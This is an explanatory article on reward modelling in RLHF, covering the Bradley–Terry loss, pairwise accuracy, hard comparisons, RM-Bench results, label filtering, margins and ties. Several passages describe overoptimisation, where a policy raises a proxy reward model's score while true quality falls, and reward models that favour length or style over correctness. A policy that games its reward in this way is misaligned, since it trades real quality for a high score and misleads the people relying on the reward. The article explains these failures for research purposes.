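# Hard comparisons, richer rewards and reward-model accuracy in RLHF

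## What does a reward model do in RLHF, and what makes a comparison hard?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its responses are better. Developers use it where they can recognise a good response but cannot write down a rule for one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origin to such problems. Today RLHF is one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, say, a mathematical answer is right. RLHF is used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness and judgement.

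People cannot score every response that a language model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons of responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, and training pushes the language model towards responses with higher numbers.

### The pipeline

The recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built on GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe its three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers for these steps.

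The first step was supervised training. Labellers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This produced the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, and for a language model it is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

For the second step, the team sampled several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labellers ranked four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs. It was a supervised model like the one from the first step, except that its last layer output a single number instead of predicting the next word. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they kept all the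 pairs from one prompt together.

The third step needed no new labels. The policy answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores, with a penalty for drifting from the supervised model it started as. Developers can repeat the last two steps with new comparisons of the improved policy's answers. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Developers have since added many more stages to this recipe, but they still use comparisons to train a reward model and the reward model to train the policy.

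### From comparisons to scores

A labeller who marks response A as better than response B gives no indication of how much better it is. Turning such marks into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that the labeller perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula holds exactly.

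The gap between the scores of A and B is the logarithm of the predicted odds that a labeller will prefer A. If A scores 0.2 more than B, the odds are about 1.2 to 1 and the predicted probability is 55%, which is close to an even split. If A scores 3 more, the odds are about 20 to 1 and the probability is 95%.

Training minimises the average, over all labelled pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

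If the reward model scores response A 3 points above response B, the loss is 0.05 when the labeller chose A and 3.05 when the labeller chose B. With a gap of 0.2, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80. A mistake therefore raises the loss much more when the gap is large. Each label records only a winner, but the model can still learn how large the gap should be if many labellers judge the same pair, because the loss is lowest when the gap equals the log odds of their votes. If 55 out of 100 labellers choose A, for example, training moves the gap towards 0.2.

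The loss determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. A score of 7 therefore means nothing alone, and scores for different prompts are not comparable without a further convention. Ouyang and colleagues' convention was to shift the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

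### Accuracy counts order, and training uses gaps

The usual test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the labels. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) count a pair as correct if the reward model's score difference, r(A) − r(B), has the same sign as the difference in true reward, the quality that the reward model is meant to track. The size of either difference doesn't matter, so a pair with a true gap of 0.01 counts as much as a pair with a true gap of 3.

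In practice nobody observes the true reward, so labels take its place. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the preferences of labellers whose judgements they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but this rate alone doesn't show whether the reward models had reached the highest possible accuracy. Assume that labellers judge independently. If every pair split them in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would imply majorities of about 84%, and a reward model that always predicted the majority choice would score 84%. If labellers were instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would agree just as often, but no reward model could do better than 72.6%. Interpreting an accuracy figure therefore requires knowing why the difficult pairs were hard to judge.

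Policy training uses the scores in another way. The standard objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. In Zhao's account, the penalty keeps the policy fluent and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Farther from those responses, the reward model's scores are extrapolations, and further optimisation can raise the score while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

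This objective has an exact solution:

new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to one. The reasoning is short. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so r(y) − β log(new/starting probability) must be the same for every response. Solving that for the new probability gives the formula. Constants added to all the scores for a prompt disappear into Z. A very large β leaves the policy where it began, and a β near zero piles all the probability on the highest-scoring response.

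So training multiplies the starting odds between any two responses by exp(gap/β). With β = 1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.2 and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. These factors equal the Bradley–Terry odds that a labeller prefers the higher-reward response. With β = 0.1, the same gaps multiply the starting odds by 7.4 and about ten trillion. If β is small, a difference that labellers could barely see can therefore make the policy clearly favour one response.

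Accuracy doesn't fully describe a reward model, as two hypothetical models show. Both rank three responses, A, B and C, in the correct order, so both have an accuracy of 100%. The starting policy gives each response the same probability, and β is 1.

| Response | Score, first model | Trained policy | Score, second model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 90.0% | 3.0 | 51.2% |
| B | 0.2 | 5.5% | 2.9 | 46.3% |
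| C | 0.0 | 4.5% | 0.0 | 2.5% |

If the first model's gaps are the true ones, the second model ranks every response correctly but still produces a policy that gives a poor response nearly half the time. Changing β can't correct this exactly, because β scales all the gaps by the same factor and the second model's gaps are in the wrong proportions.

Nobody can compute the exact solution for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Developers approximate it with policy gradient methods, which sample responses from the current policy, score them, and make each one more or less likely according to how its score compares with a baseline. The methods differ mainly in the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which the InstructGPT team used, estimates it with a second network and limits how far the policy can move in one update. The second network is commonly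 about as large as the policy (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026), so it uses a lot of memory. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. In the example above, RLOO would give response B an advantage of −1.3 under the first reward model and +1.4 under the second, so the choice of reward model determines whether training makes B less or more likely. GRPO's division cancels any uniform scaling of the scores, but B's advantage still changes sign. The reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the policy's own responses, also affects how fast training moves.

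Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy untrained. It uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so any transformation that preserved that order would leave the selection unchanged. Both models in the example would select A whenever it appeared in the sample. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the method's distance from the starting policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The distance grows slowly because the method only chooses among responses drawn from the starting policy.

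### Close, subtle and disputed comparisons

An even split among labellers can come about in three unrelated ways, and the correct output of a reward model is different in each.

A comparison is close when the true rewards of the two responses are nearly equal. For example, one accurate summary of a news article might open with the date and another with the place. A correct reward model gives them almost the same score, so the preference probability is near 50%. If a reward model instead scores the wrong one higher by 0.01, the policy will hardly change, but the mistake still counts as a full error in pairwise accuracy.

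A comparison is subtle when the true rewards differ clearly but the difference is hard to detect. For example, two proofs may be identical until the ninth line, where one divides by a quantity that could be zero. Only the other proof is valid, so a correct reward model would score it much higher, by 3 or more on the Bradley–Terry scale. Hurried labellers might split evenly, or even favour the flawed proof if it reads more smoothly. A reward model trained on an even split would learn a gap of zero, and more labels of the same quality would only make that wrong estimate more precise. Labellers with more time, more expertise or better tools would help.

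A comparison is disputed when informed people disagree because they want different things. Lambert gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins with sympathy and suggests a single calm rehearsal. Someone can prefer the blunt reply without having overlooked a fact. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, models such cases by giving each annotator their own hidden reward function. If 60% of people prefer the warm reply by a reward gap of 3 and 40% prefer the blunt one by the same gap, a randomly chosen person will pick the warm reply 59% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry reward model will learn a gap of about 0.37. That gap correctly predicts how often people will pick the warm reply, but it describes nobody's preference, because everyone in the example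 has a strong one. A correct output would give the two groups and their sizes, which a single number cannot do. Developers who still want one number have to decide whose preference it should represent, and fitting the pooled labels is also such a decision.

Comparison datasets don't usually mark these kinds, and vote shares don't reveal them, but more information about the labellers might. Extra time or expert help should increase agreement on a subtle pair but not on a disputed one. A labeller asked twice should give the same answer on a disputed pair but waver on a close one. Without checks like these, the pairs called "hard" are a mixture of different kinds.

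The mixture matters when choosing training data. Zhao points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn about format and refusals but little about subtle truthfulness, whereas very similar pairs bring noisy and expensive labels. Both warnings are plausible, and they conflict less than they first appear to, because the first is a reason to collect subtle comparisons and the second is a reason to avoid close ones.

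### Gold reward models

To tell whether a policy has really improved, researchers need a measure of the true reward. People can provide one by judging samples of the policy's responses, but a careful study needs a great many judgements. Gao and colleagues explain that this is because estimating a preference probability takes many labels, the effects are small, and fitting a curve across model sizes requires repeated measurements. They therefore replaced the people with a gold reward model, a strong reward model whose scores they treat as the true reward during an experiment.

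Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and held back a tenth for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest to serve as proxies. Then they optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model, which stood in for the truth, to measure how far the proxy and gold scores diverged throughout optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the same method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It uses up to 300,000 comparisons at 300 per prompt, a density that few projects with human labellers could afford.

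The drawback is that the judge in these experiments does not behave like a group of people. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner. A pair with nearly equal scores got the same kind of label as a pair with very different scores, and labelling it again would have given the same result. Close comparisons therefore lack the inconsistency that makes them difficult in human data. The team also found that the proxies were miscalibrated because the labels did not reflect the gold model's confidence, and they rescaled the scores afterwards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also varies the amount of noise in the preferences, which brings the setting closer to careless or tired labelling.

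A single gold model cannot reproduce disputed comparisons, because it has only one set of preferences, and adding noise to its labels does not imitate two groups who want different things. It reproduces subtle comparisons only partly. A small proxy may miss a distinction that the gold model draws, but the gold model's labels always match its own standard, whereas a hurried labeller can overlook a flaw. The gold model also makes mistakes. The one Gao and colleagues used was trained on labels from people who agreed on about 73% of pairs, and their results would have counted a policy that exploited its mistakes as an improvement.

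## Should a reward model be trained on hard comparisons?

During policy training, the reward model compares responses from the same policy to the same prompt, and those responses grow more alike as training goes on. In the three-response example above, two samples from the starting policy are the same response a third of the time. After training on the first reward model, which puts 90% of the probability on response A, they are the same 82% of the time. Real responses seldom match word for word, but a trained policy tends towards variations on a few good answers. Two such variations form a close pair, or a subtle one if one of them contains a mistake. A reward model trained only on good answers paired with bad ones has had few examples of either kind.

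In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that once PPO had shifted their policy, the reward model gave nearly the same score to the policy's different responses to a prompt. Their remedy, MetaRM, adds a step to each update of the reward model. It first nudges the parameters to spread out the scores of the shifted policy's responses, then computes the ordinary loss on human-labelled pairs at the nudged parameters and uses that loss to make the actual update. They report improvement over three to four rounds of RLHF. But bunched scores are a fault only if the responses differ in quality. The spreading step uses no labels, so it cannot distinguish responses that differ subtly in quality from responses that are about equally good.

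Easy pairs may also teach a reward model to rely on surface patterns. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, shuffling the data differently each time. They measured each pair's preference strength as the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, averaged across the ten models. In one strong pair, with a gap of 9.16, a user asks for a singer's home address, and one response refuses while the other gives an address. A reward model can rank that pair correctly by detecting the refusal. When they trained a reward model on only the strongest tenth of the pairs, its training loss fell quickly towards zero while its validation loss rose, and they concluded that it had learned surface patterns.

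The Bradley–Terry loss helps to explain this. On a pair that everyone judges the same way, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so the data set no limit on the gap. On an evenly split pair, the average loss rises with the gap, from 0.69 at zero to 1.55 at 3. Close pairs whose labels reflect the real split in judgments therefore keep the scores from spreading too far, even though they provide almost no information about which response is better.

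### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models respond to content or to style. Earlier benchmarks often took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. RM-Bench instead used GPT-4o to write both responses in most pairs. For chat prompts, the team inserted a factual error into a correct answer and had people check the result. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, using known answers and unit tests to tell them apart. For safety prompts, they paired refusals with compliant responses and used an uncensored model to generate the harmful ones.

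The team then produced three versions of each response: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy covers the comparisons where the correct response is more elaborate in style, normal accuracy those where the styles match, and hard accuracy those where the incorrect response is more elaborate.

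In one example, a correct one-sentence answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The results of three show how differently style can affect them:

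| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork's model had the best average, but it scored below chance on hard comparisons, with 28.4% accuracy in mathematics and 30.7% in code. A model that failed to notice the errors would score about 50%, so style was pulling the Skywork model's scores towards wrong answers. SOLAR's scores show the opposite pattern, which suggests a bias towards plainer responses. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current reward models do.

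Accuracy on hard comparisons also seems to matter for the policy. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models, each trained on a different dataset of 60,000 pairs, with policies trained against them using PPO. The reward models' RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the policies' results on mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for an older benchmark, RewardBench. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only four reward models.

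RM-Bench shows that reward models trained on the usual data had learned to favor style, but it didn't test whether training on subtle pairs would remove that bias. Subtle pairs may not be necessary. A pair in which a short correct answer beats a long and obviously wrong one is easy to label, and it also gives the model evidence against favoring length. On this view, the training data needs pairs in which the worse answer has the style that reward models tend to favor, and some of those pairs can be easy.

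### A simulation of ambiguous labels

The main argument against hard pairs is that people label them badly. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. Each prompt was a list of ten random numbers with two possible responses, whose true rewards were equal and opposite and differed by between 0 and 4. They trained a small network on 16,384 comparisons. In a share of these ranging from 10% to 80%, they replaced the true preference probability with a random one between 0.4 and 0.6. They tested the network on clean data and measured its regret, the true reward lost by always choosing the response with the higher estimated score. Regret rose with the share of altered pairs and varied more from run to run. The same happened with two other reward functions.

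This seems to be very weak evidence about pairs that are naturally close, because the team apparently chose which pairs to alter without regard to their true gap. A pair with a gap of 3, on which labellers should pick the better response 95% of the time, could end up with nearly random labels, much like a subtle comparison judged in a hurry. When a pair is naturally close, the true probability of preferring either response is already near 0.5, so evenly split labels are accurate.

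The simulation is mild even as a model of subtle comparisons, because its noise weakens the preference for the better response without reversing it. If half the labels for pairs with a gap of 3 are coin tosses, the better response wins 73% of the votes instead of 95%. The learned gap shrinks from 3 to about 1, but the order stays the same. Regret here depends only on order, so enough data would bring it back down. The experiment measures how much harder it is to find the order from 16,384 labels when many carry almost no information. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs, but they did not test a filtered dataset. Dropping the altered pairs would remove their noise but leave just as few informative pairs. Real labellers can also do worse than coin tosses, as when they prefer the flawed proof that reads more smoothly, and extra data cannot correct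 that error.

### Filtering real data

Wang and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF training pairs by preference strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two weakest tenths, where the ten original models on average disagreed with the human label, did worse than chance on the validation set. Those trained on the next two tenths were about 50% accurate. Those trained on the other six did well, although the strongest tenth did not produce the best model.

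They compared the validation labels with GPT-4's, which matched on 96% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54% of pairs with a strength near zero, and only 16% of the 500 weakest. Flipping the labels in the weakest fifth of the training data made those pairs useful. The team then ran PPO without a KL penalty. Policies trained on the original reward model eventually drifted from the starting policy in sudden jumps, while those trained on reward models with flipped or softened labels drifted steadily. GPT-4 Turbo rated these steadier policies clearly better on prompts that invited harmful answers and somewhat better on ordinary requests.

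Many labels in HH-RLHF were probably wrong, and correcting them helped. It is less clear that preference strength is a safe way to find them, because it is computed from ten models trained on the same labels, and those models can share the same errors. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the two short answers about Schrödinger's cat a gap of 0.01. If the ten models also scored them almost equally, a filter would discard the pair as ambiguous, along with pairs that really are close. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the weakest labels, which suggests that about one in six of them was correct and would become wrong if all were flipped. Training on a tenth of the data alone also does not show what that tenth adds when the model is trained on the rest as well.

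Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that dropping hard pairs helped in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. To measure difficulty, the team split the data in half, trained models on one half and recorded their loss on the other. Models of different families and sizes learned the same test pairs in much the same order, so difficulty in this sense is fairly stable.

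The team then trained on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for a policy based on Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for one based on Llama-3-8B. On a smaller, curated dataset, the team reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, but performance still dropped when training reached them.

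This result doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two experiments flipped different kinds of pairs. Wang and colleagues reversed the labels on the weakest fifth of a noisy dataset. Reversing 40% of a cleaner one would flip many pairs whose labels were right, and many close pairs for which neither label is right. Gao, Li and colleagues think the hard pairs exceeded the model's capacity. In support, they found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A filter tuned on a small model may therefore discard pairs that are too subtle for that model but useful to a larger one.

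Length accounts for some of the improvement, though probably not most of it. If models learn early that longer responses tend to win, pairs in which the shorter response wins will have a high loss, and the filter will remove them. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. When AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, the gains shrink from about 16 and 10 points to 12 and 7.

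They also warn that they validated the principle only for DPO. In DPO, the policy itself has to fit the hard pairs, whereas RLHF uses a separate reward model whose size developers can choose independently. Their experiments don't show whether training a reward model on the easier half of a dataset would produce a better policy.

### Why annotators disagree

Both filters treat a hard pair as a bad label or as a task beyond the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went back to the individual votes in two datasets and found that many hard pairs are neither. MultiPref has four votes on each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five on each of 12,000. The team counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, and left out pairs on which everyone had marked a tie or only a slight preference. On that definition, 39% of MultiPref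 and 24% of HelpSteer2 diverged. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
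| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One style of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing against complying | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Annotator error is the cause that best fits a subtle comparison, since one annotator may notice a flaw that another misses. Most of the other rows describe disputes in which neither annotator has overlooked anything, such as when one wants a response of 50 words and the other wants 350.

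These percentages don't describe hard pairs in general, because Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs on which nobody felt strongly, which removed most of the close comparisons. The researchers also judged the causes of disagreement themselves, and they agreed with one another only moderately (Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the findings suggest that disagreement among annotators isn't simply carelessness.

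They also expose a weakness in filtering by score gap. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary single-score reward models on these datasets and found that the models separated disputed pairs about as widely as pairs on which annotators agreed. Using a small gap as a sign of dispute worked slightly worse than guessing. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice made little difference. A filter based on score gaps would therefore miss many disputed pairs. Filtering by votes does catch them, and the public release of HelpSteer2 had already excluded samples with high disagreement. But a reward model trained without those pairs will still have to score similar responses when a policy produces them.

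### What a misranking costs

The harm from an error on a hard pair depends on the true gap between the two responses. If a wrong score makes a policy choose the worse response, the loss equals that gap, or less if the policy chooses the worse response only some of the time. An error on a pair with a gap of 0.01 therefore causes a loss of at most 0.01, however often the policy meets that pair, while an error on a subtle pair with a gap of 3 can cause a loss of 3.

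Luo and colleagues' regret bound rests on the same reasoning. Pick a threshold η. On prompts where the true gap is smaller than η, a wrong choice costs less than η. On prompts where it is larger, a wrong choice requires the two estimated scores to be off by more than η between them. If ε is the reward model's mean squared error, this can happen on at most a share Cε/η² of prompts, for some constant C. So

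regret ≤ η + C′ε/η²,

where C′ also allows for the largest possible loss. The η that minimises the right-hand side is proportional to the cube root of ε, and so is the resulting bound. If close calls are rare, the bound improves to a multiple of ε^(1/(3 − 2α)), where α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the rarer they are. With ε = 0.001, and ignoring constants, that is 0.1 for α = 0 and about 0.03 for α = 0.5.

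Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that clear preference data is valuable. However, α describes the choices the policy will face, and deleting close pairs from the training set does not make those choices clearer.

The stakes argument is sound for a single pair of responses, but it doesn't show that a reward model is harmless if its errors all fall on close pairs, because those errors are not independent. Suppose every extra paragraph adds 0.1 to the score and takes 0.05 off the true reward. Two responses that differ by one paragraph are a close pair, and misranking them loses only 0.05. But a response that is 20 paragraphs longer scores 2 points more and is worth 1 point less, and with β = 0.1, training multiplies its odds relative to the short response by about 500 million. The bound still holds, because misranking the short and long responses loses their full true gap of 1, but looking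 only at pairs that differ by one paragraph would miss this loss.

The total error is large because the individual errors all have the same sign. In this example, each paragraph contributes an error of 0.15, so 20 paragraphs contribute 3. If the signs were random, the errors would partly cancel and typically leave a total of about 0.7.

RM-Bench shows that such shared errors occur in practice, because independent mistakes could not push hard accuracy in mathematics down to 28%. Labels on close pairs are one plausible source. When two responses are about equally good, the labeller's choice depends on whatever else sways them. One mistake on a close pair does little harm, but repeating the same mistake across many pairs does much more. If the longer response wins 55% of close pairs only because of its length, a Bradley–Terry model can learn to give it an extra 0.2 reward, which is enough to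 multiply its odds by 7.4 when β = 0.1.

### Keep, soften, relabel or drop

Close pairs are worth keeping in moderation, with softened labels. Training on them helps the reward model learn that some reward gaps should be near zero, and a label that records a tie or an even split does this better than a forced winner. Paying for more votes to settle the order would help very little. Before training, developers should check whether length, formatting or another surface feature predicts the winner among these pairs. If it does, they can balance the pairs on that feature or drop them. Close pairs are hard to identify because binary labels do not record how strong a preference is, though *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes to infer this from response metadata.

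Subtle pairs are the most worth relabelling, because errors on them do a lot of harm and the policy will produce more of them as it improves. Dropping them permanently would lose the comparisons that matter most. Softening a wrong label only makes the reward model less confident about a real difference, and flipping labels automatically is risky when the models that do it miss the same flaws as the labellers. Expert relabelling is better, and developers can reduce the expert time it takes by using a few clean labels to correct the rest, as *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does for ratings of single responses. For some subjects, developers can get correct labels more cheaply with RM-Bench's method, which is to insert a known error into a good answer or use a unit test to decide which answer is correct. When nobody can supply a reliable label, leaving the pair out is better than training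 on a misleading one, though that choice is worth reconsidering whenever the reward model gets larger.

Flipping the label on a disputed pair is wrong, because neither side has made a mistake. Clarifying the prompt can resolve some disputes. About a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined involved an ambiguous request, and it makes sense to relabel such pairs once the request says what the user wanted. For the other disputed pairs, developers should keep every vote and, where possible, record who cast it. A soft label that matches the split in votes still hides the fact that people want different things. Developers who need a single score should therefore first decide whose preference it follows on length, tone or refusals, and then label the pairs accordingly. If they drop the pairs instead, the score on these points will depend on whatever the reward model learned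 from other pairs.

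## What can a richer reward say about a hard comparison?

When an ordinary reward model gives two responses nearly equal scores, the responses may be equally good, labellers may have overlooked a difference, or opposing preferences may have cancelled out. Richer designs are meant to help distinguish these cases. Margins and models of ties mostly change the size of the gaps between scores and keep the order of the responses. Score distributions, separate scores for different qualities, pairwise functions and written reasons can also change which response ranks first. Best-of-n sampling benefits only from changes in order, whereas changes in either order or gap size affect policy training.

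### Margins, graded labels and ties

The cheapest designs keep the single score and change only the labels or the loss. Many annotation forms already ask whether the winner is "slightly better" or "much better", and the standard loss ignores the answer. One way to use it is a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m).

With a margin of m, the response the labeller preferred has to lead by m to reach the loss that a tie in scores would give without the margin. If 73% of labellers prefer A, the ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of 1. With a margin of 1 on every label for that pair, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.65, while for an evenly split pair it is still lowest at zero. Meta used a margin of this kind for Llama 2 in 2023. Margins keep the order of the responses and widen the gaps on pairs that labellers called clear. However, the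 gaps are no longer log odds, and their size depends on a number the developer chose.

Soft labels express the strength as a probability q that A is better:

loss = −q log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

As with pooled votes, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the log odds, so for a label of 70% the best gap is 0.85. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) recommends that annotation guidelines attach percentages to the verbal options, for example 70% to "slightly better". The analysis assumes that the mean label for a pair equals the probability that a random labeller would pick A. Under this assumption, graded labels lower the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit pure noise. This is because one well-judged label can give a probability that would otherwise take many votes to estimate. If the true probability is 70%, for example,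 it takes about 84 votes to estimate it with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The assumption can fail when labellers disagree. Suppose 60% of labellers find A slightly better and give it 55%, while the other 40% find B much better and give A only 5%. A wins the vote, but its average label is 35%, so a reward model trained on the graded labels ranks B first. That is an improvement only if strong preferences should count for more than weak ones. Grading helps little on subtle comparisons, because a labeller who misses a flaw will grade the wrong response as better. Graded data can also be bad. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds rating gaps to the preference labels in DPO, and bounds the resulting error at twice the smaller of the errors from using either source alone.

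Close comparisons are where labellers most need another option, because many forms force them to pick a winner. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to the learned gaps. They used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(A wins) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ e^r(B)),

with the same formula reversed for B and the remaining probability going to a tie. The parameter θ sets how readily labellers call a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At θ = 2, labellers call two equally good responses a tie a third of the time, and at θ = 5 they do so two-thirds of the time.

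Take θ = 2 and a true gap of 1. Given three options, labellers choose A 57.6% of the time, B 15.5% and a tie 26.9%. If the form has no tie option and they pick at random whenever they would have called a tie, A ends up with 71.0% and B with 29.0%. An ordinary reward model then learns a gap of log(71.0/29.0), which is about 0.90. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| True gap | Learned gap, θ = 2 | Learned gap, θ = 5 |
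|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 3.0 | 2.80 | 2.15 |

The order stays the same in every case. At θ = 2, the gaps shrink by between 7% and 11%, and since training depends on gap/β, a slightly smaller β would correct most of this. At θ = 5, the smallest gap in the table shrinks by 44% and the largest by 28%, so no single β can correct both. Giving each tie a soft label of 50% removes the noise of the coin tosses, but it produces the same vote shares on average and so the same shrunken gaps. Recovering the true gaps requires fitting the three-way formula.

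A better argument for a tie option is that labellers may not pick at random when forced to break a tie. Suppose θ = 2, the longer response is worse by 0.1, and labellers choose the longer one in 60% of forced ties. The longer response then wins 51% of the votes, so the reward model ranks the pair wrongly. A tie label prevents this, whether the loss treats it as a 50% soft label or as a third outcome.

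The experiments give little evidence of how much human tie labels would help, because Liu, Ge and Zhu had none. They instead asked two language models to mark ties among HH-RLHF's more than 160,000 pairs. Llama-3-70B found 847, and Qwen2-72B found about four times as many, 3,553. In a simulation with known rewards, the three-way model recovered the reward gaps better than the ordinary one, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. Liu, Ge and Zhu also built a correction for datasets without tie labels, which raised the pairwise accuracy of a 160-million-parameter DPO model from 53% to 60%. That result may not carry over to stronger models, because the starting accuracy was so near chance.

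### A test of gaps between right answers

Pairwise accuracy can't show whether a reward model handles ties well, because a tied pair has no correct choice. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a test of how well reward models handle ties. The test has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with several correct answers and many incorrect ones. Part of the mark depends on whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread between the best-scored and worst-scored correct answers.

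Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.0, "indigo" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. The order is perfect, but the gap between red and indigo is 2.0, while the gap between indigo and brown is only 0.5. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of red over indigo by 7.4 and the odds of indigo over brown by 1.6. The policy would learn to favour red over indigo, which is also in the rainbow, faster than it learned to favour indigo over brown, which is not.

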